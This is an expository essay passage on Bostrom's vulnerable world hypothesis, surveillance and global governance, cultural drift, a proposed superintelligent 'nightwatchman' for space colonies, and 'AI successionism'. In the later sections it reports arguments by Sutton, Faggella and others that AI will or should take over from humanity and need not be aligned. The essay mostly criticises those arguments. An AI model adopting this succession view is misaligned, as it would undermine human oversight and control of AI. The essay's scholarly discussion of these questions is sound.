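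Type 2b covers harm that builds up from many small acts. His example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than ours, in which ordinary driving and farming would warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

The remaining kind, Type 0, is an accident that nobody had an incentive to risk. People reasonably decide that a new technology is worth using and turn out to be disastrously wrong. Before the first nuclear test, American physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom considers it lucky that they made their mistake in the second calculation rather than the first.

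### Why the number of actors matters

If many people can each take an action independently, Bostrom points out, the chance that somebody takes it approaches one as their number grows. Suppose that there are N actors and that each has the same chance p of causing a disaster. The chance that a given actor does not cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So:

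P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each laboratory had a 0.1% chance a year of releasing a catastrophic germ (an invented figure), the yearly risk of at least one release would be 9.5% with 100 laboratories, 63% with 1,000, and 99.3% with 5,000. Closing half of the 5,000 would only reduce the risk to about 92%. To bring it down to 1%, a regulator would have to make each of the 5,000 about 500 times safer. This is why Bostrom asks for extremely reliable prevention. A society can survive the murders that ordinary policing fails to prevent, but it could not survive even a few successful attacks with the worst weapons.

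The actors need not be malicious. If a hundred well-meaning scientists each choose whether to publish a dangerous design, the one who most underestimates the danger is likely to publish it and so decide for everybody. Bostrom and two co-authors had earlier named this problem the "unilateralist's curse".

The formula assumes that disasters caused by different actors are independent, but laboratories copy each other's methods and mistakes. Suppose that all 5,000 rely on the same safety calculation, that it has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and that nothing else can go wrong. Then either every laboratory is safe or none is, and the chance of a disaster is 0.1% however many laboratories there are. Shared causes make at least one disaster less likely than the formula implies, but several at once more likely.

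The probability p also changes as people react to what others do. One attack might inspire imitators, which would raise p for everyone else, while a small accident might frighten governments into tightening the rules, which would lower it. If each generation of laboratories were sufficiently safer than the last, the total risk could stay well below one for ever. The calculation is therefore most worrying where the first disaster would leave nobody to learn from it.

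### Four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world

Bostrom considers four remedies. Governments could restrict technological development, narrow the range of human motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He expects little from the first two.

Halting all invention would hardly be feasible, and it would amount to permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. This policy can delay the danger, but it is not enough if defence remains much harder than attack.

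Bostrom suggests that changing people's motives so that half as many were willing to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require. Suppose the number required could lie anywhere in a 10,000-fold range, with each factor of ten equally likely, and there are currently just enough willing people for the top of the range. Halving them would then prevent only about 7.5% of the disasters (log 2 divided by log 10,000).

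Greater altruism has a similarly small effect on harms that build up from small acts. An activity might save each person who does it a fixed share of their income but devastate civilisation if half the world does it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2%, this would prevent disaster only where the saving fell between the two figures.

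The remaining options are policing, which could stop individuals from using easy weapons, and governance by a strong global institution, which could stop states from striking first. Some dangers would require both. If a single release of a germ could kill billions, one country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if its reason was respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also admits that better policing at home could make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people.

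Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what thorough policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. AI programs look for suspicious behaviour and alert an official, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name as a reminder of how else governments might use it. He estimates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person a year, governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1% of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by reducing crime, but his estimate doesn't include what people would lose by living under such surveillance.

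He calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In his view, the argument gives a pro tanto reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he does not say whether they do. He names several dangers of such measures, such as despots who can no longer be overthrown and a world government captured by a bad ideology, but says he has left out almost all discussion of the downsides because they are already well known.

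Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build such an intrusive system after a black ball appears. Treaties can take decades to negotiate and a surveillance network would take years to build, whereas a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. A government could build the network in advance and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", but suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. His more modest proposals include background checks in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine.

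His argument leaves the question of authority open. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be sufficient. Such a superpower might save civilisation, but it would still have no right to rule the people it saved, at least on Simmons's view that authority requires consent.

### Evidence that a black ball exists

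Hanson replied to a draft of the paper in a 2018 blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He thought anyone looking for new advantages of stronger government should look equally hard for new disadvantages. He also doubted a claim then common in the technology industry, that individuals and small groups can do more and more damage. Nobody had shown him a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking.

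Hanson quotes two people who had looked for a trend in the damage that small actors could do. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 200 or 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg found no strong trend. He also found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons needed large support teams.

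This is a good reply to someone who says the danger is already growing. It has less bearing on the hypothesis itself, which concerns technologies nobody has invented yet. No one would have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of weapons up to 1940. Without a trend, however, the probability of a black ball is a matter of judgement, and Bostrom accepts that his reason for stronger government is only about as strong as that probability.

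The scientist Michael Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains thinly coated in oxide. Its inhabitants have never seen fire, since carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example shows how a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it.

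He also argues that there could be an easy way to destroy everything even though this has never happened by accident. Matter can be arranged in far more ways than chance could have tried in the Earth's history, and a person who understands the relevant science can go straight to the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random.

Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, under which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own destruction nearly inevitable, even if it remains as loosely governed as it is now. He implicitly believed this for most of his life and now doubts it. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual sense, because both are about every technology people might ever develop. He thinks many enthusiasts for technology assume the friendly one without argument. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't make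 Bostrom's hypothesis likely.

He is much more hesitant about the remedy and suspects there are others. If governments do consider mass surveillance, he would like researchers to study whether it could be designed to detect catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", though he means very strong safeguards, not a literal mathematical proof. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet seems to have done individuals little harm. However, a system for stopping terrorists would need someone with the power to imprison people, which Apple lacks.

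Hanson also worries more generally that "bad cases make bad law". One can easily imagine an unlikely weapon that would justify a world police force, or an equally unlikely tyranny that would justify never creating one. He thinks such scenarios may be very hard to weigh against each other, and that existing governments handle them especially badly. He suggests that the best lesson may be to improve how governments work in general.

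### Invention is not a lottery

The urn also gives a misleading picture of research, because scientists do not draw inventions at random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that every technology grows out of earlier ones through traceable steps. He proposes mapping the possible routes, like the technology trees in strategy games, so that governments can identify catastrophic technologies in advance and prevent their development. This would not require monitoring all research, just as a mechanic can repair a car without monitoring every part because he knows roughly how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail.

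Bostrom partly anticipated this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours, or strings that connect some of them, and he replaces the single hand with many people reaching in at once. The two therefore disagree mainly about how much anyone could know beforehand. On Nielsen's planet, the crucial part of the map would stay blank until chemists discovered fire, when the danger would begin. A good map could also help a terrorist, and Bostrom warns that studying risks can spread dangerous information. Mapping seems most useful for dangers that experts already partly understand, such as engineered germs.

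Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create the enemies it is meant to catch. In Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie comes to despise humanity after seeing Red Guards beat her father to death, and she invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suspects that totalitarian rule radicalises many real people in a similar way, so policing that moved towards totalitarianism would enlarge the apocalyptic residual. A novel is weak evidence for this, and he calls for more research. If he is right, surveillance would increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation while reducing each one's chance of success, so the total risk could rise or fall.

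A related objection is that states have killed far more people than lone fanatics. By some estimates, the Mongol conquests killed about a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed around a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state responsible for suppressing dangerous technology would have a motive to develop the technologies it denied to everyone else, using powerful AI to watch people and perhaps nuclear weapons to deter rebels.

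In a note, Bostrom considers the possibility that rulers might kill much of their own population once an AI police force can put down any revolt and robots can do the work. He argues that in many such cases a ruler would have less reason to kill, since the police would keep him in power anyway and automation would make it cheap to give everybody a good life. This might reassure us about a ruler who wanted only power or money, but it would not restrain one who killed for an ideology, as the Khmer Rouge did.

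Some opponents of a world police force would rather rely on protective inventions. Cheap vaccines and better masks could make an engineered germ much less dangerous, and faster research might bring them sooner. Bostrom agrees that an affordable defence would remove a vulnerability. But faster research would also bring new weapons sooner, and the defence has to be ready before someone uses the weapon. He thinks there may never be an adequate defence against nuclear weapons.

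### A guard on every spacecraft

Ćirković thinks that settling space would be the strongest protection against almost every catastrophe of this kind, partly because people could test risky inventions far from everyone else. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It argues that a few dangers would grow with the number of settled stars, and that no settlers should leave the solar system without a guard.

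The idea appeared earlier in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario about delaying superintelligence until that year. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit that wrote the scenario, released it in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026) and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement, on the government of space, suggests that every probe sent to colonise another star might have to carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop the colonists from sending out their own probes to seize resources that belong to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people's rights. Forethought gives the machine more duties.

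Forethought's argument does not depend on wars between stars. Even if defence is so much easier than attack that each star system can safely govern itself, one rogue system could still cause three kinds of harm:

- **Unconstrained expansion.** Settlers might race to claim territory and burn up much of what they found to make their probes go faster. This would favour those who care only about acquiring more, much as competition does in Bostrom's account of evolution. Forethought is unsure how much the race would waste.
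- **Galactic existential risks.** A reckless civilisation might be able to destroy everything within its reach. It might, for instance, trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.
- **Suffering on an astronomical scale.** A cruel or misguided colony could create far more suffering than factory farming does now, and strong defences would prevent outsiders from intervening.

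Punishment after the fact would not deter any of these crimes. News of a crime in one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next, and a police force would take at least as long to arrive. Each neighbour would also prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. Vacuum decay would leave neither offenders nor anyone to punish them. Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and preventive.

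The nightwatchman would therefore travel with the first settlers and remain more powerful than anyone else in their star system. It would watch large industrial sites, audit the use of computers, and stop anyone from building a superintelligence that could interfere with it. No probe could leave for another star without a copy of the nightwatchman. Otherwise, the inhabitants could live as they liked. The nightwatchman might also enforce contracts between distant stars, and possibly collect taxes. A legitimate authority could change the machine's rules by sending an update, for example after a vote to add a prohibition.

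Forethought supports the proposal with the many-actors argument, writing that over billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, some system is statistically certain to go wrong. In a footnote, it makes an exception for vacuum decay, which may be physically impossible, and cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that someone with the most advanced technology could trigger it deliberately. If that is right, the chance that anyone ever does so is at most 25%, however many civilisations there are. The other two harms fit the formula better, because colonies would drift apart culturally, making their failures fairly independent.

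The same numbers make the nightwatchman very hard to build. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would need 10^15 machines. To keep the expected number of failures over the whole future to 0.01, each machine's chance of ever failing could be no more than 1 in 10^17. Forethought admits that nobody can come close to this reliability today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible.

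It also concedes that the proposal is a form of lock-in. Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could end moral and social progress, while rogue settlers would get around or rewrite rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Even a short list of prohibitions needs definitions, and the *AI 2040* supplement acknowledges that a superintelligence might need considerable thought to decide exactly what counts as torture or slavery.

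A design flaw would also be dangerous. If every nightwatchman were identical, one bug could put every colony at risk. Different designs would not all fail together, but having more of them would make it more likely that at least one was faulty. Variety would therefore limit the damage from a fault that made a machine oppress its own colony, but increase the risk of vacuum decay, for which a single faulty machine could be enough.

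Some people would also find life under permanent surveillance less free and less worth living. Forethought suggests that the machines could switch themselves off once the universe had expanded so far that vacuum decay in one galaxy could no longer spread to the others. Most of the people who will ever live might be born after that, free of the machines' surveillance but with no protection from a ruler who wanted to make them suffer.

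Forethought would not trust any present government with such power, because a system that can find terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build AI that provably does only what its rules allow. If nobody can guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow list, Forethought says "we would probably oppose it".

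## The argument for letting values and ways of life change

Under Forethought's proposal, machines would enforce a short list of prohibitions and otherwise leave people alone. Hanson doubts that any government could control distant settlers for long, and he worries more about a government that keeps everybody at home. Some writers on AI would even be content for machines to replace us. Between them, they make three arguments: that our generation has no more right than earlier ones to decide which values last, that a world with a single culture is bad at correcting its mistakes, and that some machines might deserve to succeed us.

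### Values our ancestors would have rejected

The English treated birth outside marriage as a serious moral matter until the early twentieth century. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes in *Future value change* that it has since arguably lost all moral significance in England. Chastity matters much less in Western countries than it did before the 1960s, and sustainability became a widely shared value only late in the twentieth century. If the English of 1850 had been able to fix their values permanently, they would have kept the stigma of illegitimacy, and most of their descendants are glad they could not.

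According to the parity argument, we are in the same position as the Victorians. Our values seem obviously right to us, as theirs did to them. If a government may rule out a future because people now would dislike its values, a Victorian government would have been entitled to rule out our present society.

In the 2023 blog post *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson builds on his earlier point that values change faster when the economy does. He expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If culture keeps pace, as he thinks it roughly has for 100,000 years, twenty years could bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. Our descendants would soon have values very different from ours even if nobody built AI.

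He thinks that if people had understood what was coming, most would probably have voted against most of the changes in history. About fifty years ago, he writes, the public thought it could foresee a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and it basically voted no. So if change has been good overall, that is partly because people didn't know what it would bring. If the public could foresee each new change, it might block them one by one until progress ended.

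Hanson had already used similar reasoning against the philosopher David Chalmers, who predicted conflicts between humans and more capable machines. In *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he replied that such conflicts are common between generations. In a 2012 comment on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, he admitted that "value totalitarianism" is one possible response to such conflicts. But he observed that although parents do teach values, people are often revolted by the idea of brainwashing children until they can no longer question what they have learned. Someone replied to the comment that one could also call a computer virus our child.

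The parity argument shows that our disapproval is not enough to condemn a future, but not that the future will be good. We judge past changes by the values those changes produced, so we might have called any other changes progress too. Someone could also accept that the Victorians were entitled to act on their convictions but say they were mistaken about illegitimacy.

The argument is strongest against permanent restrictions. Victorian governments wrote their morals into law, and later parliaments repealed much of it. Those laws would have done us far more harm if nobody could have repealed them. A ban on implants that edit motives would be fairly easy to defend against the parity argument if voters could lift it in ten years, but a ruler who permanently fixed what people may care about could not appeal to that possibility of repeal.

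Hanson still sees a role for government. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), a Quillette essay, he argues that the organisations that make and use AI bear most of the harm from its mistakes, so they already have good reason to test it. Where outsiders might suffer more, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance. People could also buy insurance that pays out if AI suddenly takes most jobs. A government could adopt these measures without taking a view on what future people should value.

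### Cultural drift

Hanson defends change, but in *Our Big Oops* he explains why he thinks much recent change in values may have been harmful. Humans succeed by copying useful behaviour from each other, and natural selection removes cultures whose behaviour serves them badly. Selection works only if there are enough different cultures, under enough pressure, to keep up with changes in their surroundings and random changes in their norms. Otherwise, norms move away from what helps a culture survive, which Hanson calls cultural drift. He compares it to a car that leaves the road because the driver reacts too slowly for the bends.

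Three hundred years ago, conditions favoured norms that helped cultures survive. The human population took roughly a thousand years to double, so people's surroundings changed slowly. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures lived largely apart, and when one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. The peasant cultures have given way to a few hundred national ones and then, in Hanson's view, to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die out, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

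Hanson worries about norms that an individual can't easily defy. A couple can decide to have five children, but they can't by themselves change the long education and the career paths that make a large family hard to manage. He is not worried about technology or business methods, which one firm can change and others can copy.

Variety can lower the risk that every culture fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a culture has a 10% chance each century of adopting a norm that eventually ruins it. Over a thousand years, a single world culture would have about a 65% chance of ruin. With ten independent cultures facing the same odds, the chance that all ten failed would be about 1.4%, and any survivors could take over from those that failed.

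More independent cultures make the world safer from ruinous norms, because a single culture that avoids such a norm can repopulate the world. Bostrom applies nearly the same reasoning to laboratories but concludes that more independent laboratories mean more danger, because any one of them could kill everyone by releasing a germ. The difficult case is a culture whose norms lead it to build such a germ. Variety would protect the world against most of that culture's mistakes but expose it to the release of the germ.

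The evidence that harmful drift has already begun is mixed. Hanson considers low fertility the most plausible case. He also lists rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and too much spending on education and medicine. These have other possible explanations. For example, people may want more medicine as they get richer. Fertility is a better example because it directly affects how many people carry on a culture.

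Hanson expects that if present trends continue, the world's population and economy will peak and then decline, and innovation will stop. Small, insular religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling about every twenty years. A group of 400,000 people that grew at this rate for three centuries would reach about 13 billion. Hanson thinks the descendants of such groups would become rich and peaceful, merge into a new world culture, and begin to drift in their turn.

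Hanson admits the remedies are unattractive. Splitting the world into many isolated groups would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease might restore selection, but would cause terrible harm. AI would add to selection among cultures only if AI systems were free to develop their own cultures. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, he said at a 2024 conference that the problem scared him.

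This argument fits awkwardly with parity. If we have no standing to reject our descendants' values, it is unclear how Hanson can reject those of recent activists. He answers that a lineage that dies out can't achieve anything, whatever its values. That gives almost everyone a reason to want their culture to survive, but only as a means to the other things they value. Bostrom's unconscious modules would survive very well but keep nothing their conscious ancestors valued.

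### Why a world government might ban settlement

Settling other stars could restore variety, because people light-years apart could not easily share one culture, but Hanson expects a stable world government to prevent such settlement. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, he notes that human organisations have kept growing in size and scope, and that futurists keep finding problems for a world government to solve, such as overpopulation, economic competition and value drift. If a world government had solved these problems, an independent colony could undo its work, because the colony's population could explode, its values could drift, and its industries could outcompete those at home. Independent colonies would also lower the status of the people running the central government.

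Banning colonies would be simpler for the government than controlling them from a distance. Settlers 25 light-years away who asked for permission to do something would wait 50 years for an answer. A single colony that escaped control and kept expanding could undo the government's success with all the others, and this risk would grow with the number of colonies.

Hanson explained why timing matters in an earlier book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. While the Earth's economy is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced forces can overrun rebels who left earlier. Once growth and invention slow, that becomes much harder, and settlers far enough out can ignore whatever happens behind them. A government that wanted to limit variety among settlers would have to act before then.

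The same chapter gives a reason to doubt that settlement would preserve much variety. Only those who expand as fast as possible stay at the leading edge, so Hanson expects the settlers there to adopt similar strategies and spend very little on luxuries. He thinks they could still find value and happiness in their hard lives. Their art and languages might vary enormously, but competition would leave them little room to vary in how they used their resources. He offers this tentatively, estimating at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

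### Four possible end points

Hanson compares the ban with other long-run outcomes in *Our Likely Future Filter*. He coined the term "great filter" for whatever stops dead matter from developing into a civilisation that others could see from far away. The visible universe contains something like 10^24 planets and appears to be dead, so the filter must be enormous. Hanson guesses that a substantial part of it still lies ahead of us. He sees four end points:

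1. Fairly free expeditions settle other stars. Their descendants become varied enough to restart healthy cultural evolution, though some of them may later fight for control of the Earth.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half a billion years for which the Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Expeditions leave, but a government on Earth constrains them so tightly and permanently that they can neither threaten it nor develop a healthy variety of cultures.
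4. An entrenched world government lets nobody leave.

Hanson thinks the total ban is more likely than either the catastrophe or permanent control of the settlers. New civilisations could arise even after quite large disasters, and he does not think a full-scale nuclear war today would prevent this. He thinks controlling settlers forever would be extremely hard. A ban would be much easier for a government to maintain, especially after invention has run out, when the government would no longer need to adapt and would only have to keep control of the Earth. Present trends also make a ban more likely, because travel and trade are merging cultures while states become larger and more capable. Hanson expects these trends to resume after any collapse, and to continue if AIs come to dominate society.

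Forethought's nightwatchmen would attempt the kind of permanent control that Hanson considers very difficult, though for a narrower purpose. They would let each colony live as it liked, so many cultures might survive. But they would also prevent conquest, which would remove some of the selection that Hanson thinks cultures need.

A reader of Hanson's post objected that the ban would have to last for half a billion years, and that nothing seems that permanent. This is a strong objection, because a government with a 1% chance of losing control in any million years would have less than a 1% chance of lasting for 500 million. To have an even chance, it would need to keep the risk to about 0.14% per million years. Hanson expects a ban because one escaped ship could start everything the government wants to prevent, but this also makes the ban fragile. A new government could reimpose the ban after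 each collapse, but only if nobody had left in the meantime. Still, even a ban that lasted a million years would be a lock-in by any ordinary standard.

### Machines that deserve to inherit

Some people think that replacement by machines could be good in itself. Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, described "AI successionists" as people who see AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it wrong to align AI with human values, even if failing to do so leads to our extinction. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that this label obscures a more common view in Silicon Valley, whose holders also want posthumans to replace our species but want to become those posthumans themselves, perhaps by uploading their minds. A law against replacing humanity would have to specify whether it covered people who transformed themselves in this way.

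Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, hosts The Trajectory, a podcast with a series on posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He also organised an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. People connected with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to in.gr's *Όταν οι μηχανές θα κληρονομήσουν τη Γη* (2026). When the former congressman Brad Carson objected that AI should remain a tool, Faggella joked that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

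Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. He requires it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers, as life on Earth has done. He calls these powers "potentia", a term from Spinoza. The successor need not share our tastes or keep any humans alive. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) reads Faggella as claiming that we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro says he used to believe something similar.

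These conditions would exclude Bostrom's unconscious economy and any machine that did one pointless thing forever. Faggella has therefore called for international coordination, so that companies do not race to build an unworthy machine. Someone who shares his aim might support a long moratorium, at least until somebody can tell whether a machine is conscious.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, asks much less of a successor. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he argued that we should prepare for succession and not fear it. He gave four reasons to expect it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.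 Sutton concludes that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably take over. He thinks we may regard these systems as our offspring and be proud of them. In his view, we can try to give them good values, as parents do, but it is presumptuous to insist on how the whole future must go. He also wants change to be voluntary.

A restriction would be an attempt to change Sutton's starting point, because his conclusion would no longer follow if the leading states agreed to stop. Even if succession were inevitable, it could still be bad. Sutton also wants the change to be voluntary, but most people would presumably refuse to make way for machines, so a succession that required their consent might never happen.

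Some people who expect AI to take over do not welcome it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo describes talking to someone who was building AI at a large laboratory. He told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought it better than everyone dying. He was forecasting that AI would take over, which does not support the claim that machines deserve to.

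Others would reject any successor to humanity, however admirable. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* describes a view on which humanity is itself a valuable thing that we should conserve. On this view, we may refuse to exchange humanity for a better species, just as someone may refuse to exchange an old cathedral for a slightly finer new one.

Deciding what counts as better is also hard. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and succession* agrees with its warning against maximising a formal measure, such as entropy or intelligence. He would distrust the mathematics if it gave the highest score to a uniform cloud of gas. Faggella's potentia would have the same problem if anyone tried to turn it into a number.

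### The fragility of value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shaped it came, in detail, from human morality. He imagined minds that had nearly all our values but didn't dislike boredom, and so might find the best experience available to them and repeat it for ever. Minds that shared all our values except a concern for consciousness might build something like Bostrom's unconscious economy.

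How much a small omission matters depends on how the ingredients of a good future combine. Suppose there are ten, each scored from 0 to 1. If the worth of a future is their average, losing one removes a tenth of the total, but if it is their product, losing one removes everything. Yudkowsky holds that some values, though not all, are like factors in a product. Consciousness is a convincing example, while music seems more like one term in a sum.

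The claim also assumes agents powerful enough to pursue their goals to the extreme. Two people with slightly different tastes will choose similar meals from an ordinary menu. If each could rearrange a galaxy to suit themselves, the results might have almost nothing in common, because neither would protect anything that mattered only to the other.

Yudkowsky thinks that people have standards for judging changes in their values, and he wants later minds to inherit those standards too. He does not want to keep the morals of 2009 forever. This suggests an answer to the parity argument. Opponents of slavery could appeal to ideas of fairness that many of its defenders partly shared, but no such appeal would have worked on a machine that cared only about paperclips.

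In *Regulating Infinity*, Hanson attributes to these futurists the premise that the space of possible values is vast and that most of it is far from our own values. We cannot infer from that alone which values our descendants will hold. Hopster argues that a possible change in values is realistic only if it has some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. He borrows the example of a world in which people value nothing except the pleasure of scratching their knees. Nothing we know strictly excludes that world, but it has no such support. Competition among uploads and faulty training of AI are at least mechanisms by which values could change, so the outcomes Yudkowsky fears deserve more attention than the knee-scratching world.

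### How fragility can justify control

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined where such fears lead in *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, an essay series he began in January 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.) If small differences in values can make the future nearly worthless, we have a strong reason to control what AI values. But people's values differ too, and in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to machines. After long reflection, your values and your neighbour's might differ greatly, and if either of you could remake the universe, the other might find the result nearly worthless. The same may be true of your grandchildren, or of you in fifty years. Taken this far, the argument gives everyone a reason to seize power before somebody else does.

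One response is to doubt that value is so fragile, and another is to divide power. If a thousand groups each shaped a thousandth of the galaxy, a group that left out something vital would spoil only its own share. This resembles Hanson's case for variety, but something would have to stop one group from taking all the shares.

Hanson has accused people who fear AI of "othering" it, meaning distrusting it because it is different. Carlsmith takes the accusation seriously in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?*, but points out that a machine that kills people to take their resources would be dangerous however much it resembled us. Hanson also expects human values to drift. Carlsmith argues that if they drifted so far that our descendants' world was worthless by our standards, we would have a reason to want more influence over our descendants as well as over AI, and AI with alien values would be no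 more acceptable than before.

This conclusion troubles Carlsmith, and he looks for limits on such control in other essays in the series. In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, whose title refers to an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips, he argues that our own values include tolerance and respect for other people's boundaries, so treating everyone with different aims as an obstacle would betray those values. *On the Abolition of Man* responds to the writer C. S. Lewis, who feared that a generation able to choose its successors' values would enslave them. Carlsmith argues there that some ways of influencing values are much worse than others, and that creating a person who will have certain motives differs from brainwashing one who already exists.

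Kindness does not remove the danger, however. Carlsmith's opening essay discusses Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and lived among them in Alaska until one killed him. Carlsmith offers no formula for how much control is too much, but his argument weakens any claim that fragility alone entitles a government to manage future values. Its officials would have values of their own, and if small differences in values are as harmful as Yudkowsky thinks, everyone else would have reason to fear them too.

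### Improvement, luck or adaptation

How far we should trust future changes in values depends partly on why past changes turned out well, if they did. One explanation is that people improved their morals through argument and experience. In that case, governments should protect the conditions that allowed this, such as free speech and the chance to try new ways of living. A permanent restriction on values would prevent further improvement. But this explanation does not support changes with other causes. If a company rewired its customers' motives to sell them more, nobody would have learned anything. The explanation supports letting machines succeed humans only if the machines would respond to moral reasons as people do, and a superintelligence might discover every moral truth without caring about any of them.

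Perhaps we were lucky, a possibility that Bostrom raised and Hanson allows in his Quillette essay. Cautious people might then want to halt change while things are going well. Hanson says that halting change, or giving a central power control over it, may be worth considering, though he denies that AI is the fundamental problem. But if our present values came from a series of accidents, we would have little reason to think them the best available, and so little reason to make them permanent.

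Hopster takes seriously the idea that moral norms are often responses to the problems of living together. If so, new conditions would bring new values, whatever legislators wanted. Hanson's *Our Big Oops* also links values to living conditions. It suggests that the hard life of farmers required discipline, religion and obedience, and that over the last few centuries wealth and peace have let people return to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less war. If he is right, part of what we call moral progress results from survival becoming easier. It could reverse if survival became hard again, as it would for Bostrom's crowded uploads. A government that wanted to protect these values would do better to keep people prosperous than to pass laws about what they may value.

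These explanations can all be partly true, and each may fit some changes better than others. Hopster recommends looking for realistic changes in values that would do especially serious harm, and does not try to predict which values will come next. He compares the problem to climate change, where recent debate suggests that decision-makers may gain little from precise probabilities for every scenario.

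## The argument for restricting only what would close off later choice

On one view, our descendants may know better than we do, so governments should forbid only the steps that later people could not undo and let those people decide the rest. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have developed the best-known versions of the idea. Critics reply that almost any large change is hard to undo, and that a rule for keeping the future open would itself have to be hard to remove.

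### Ord's three phases

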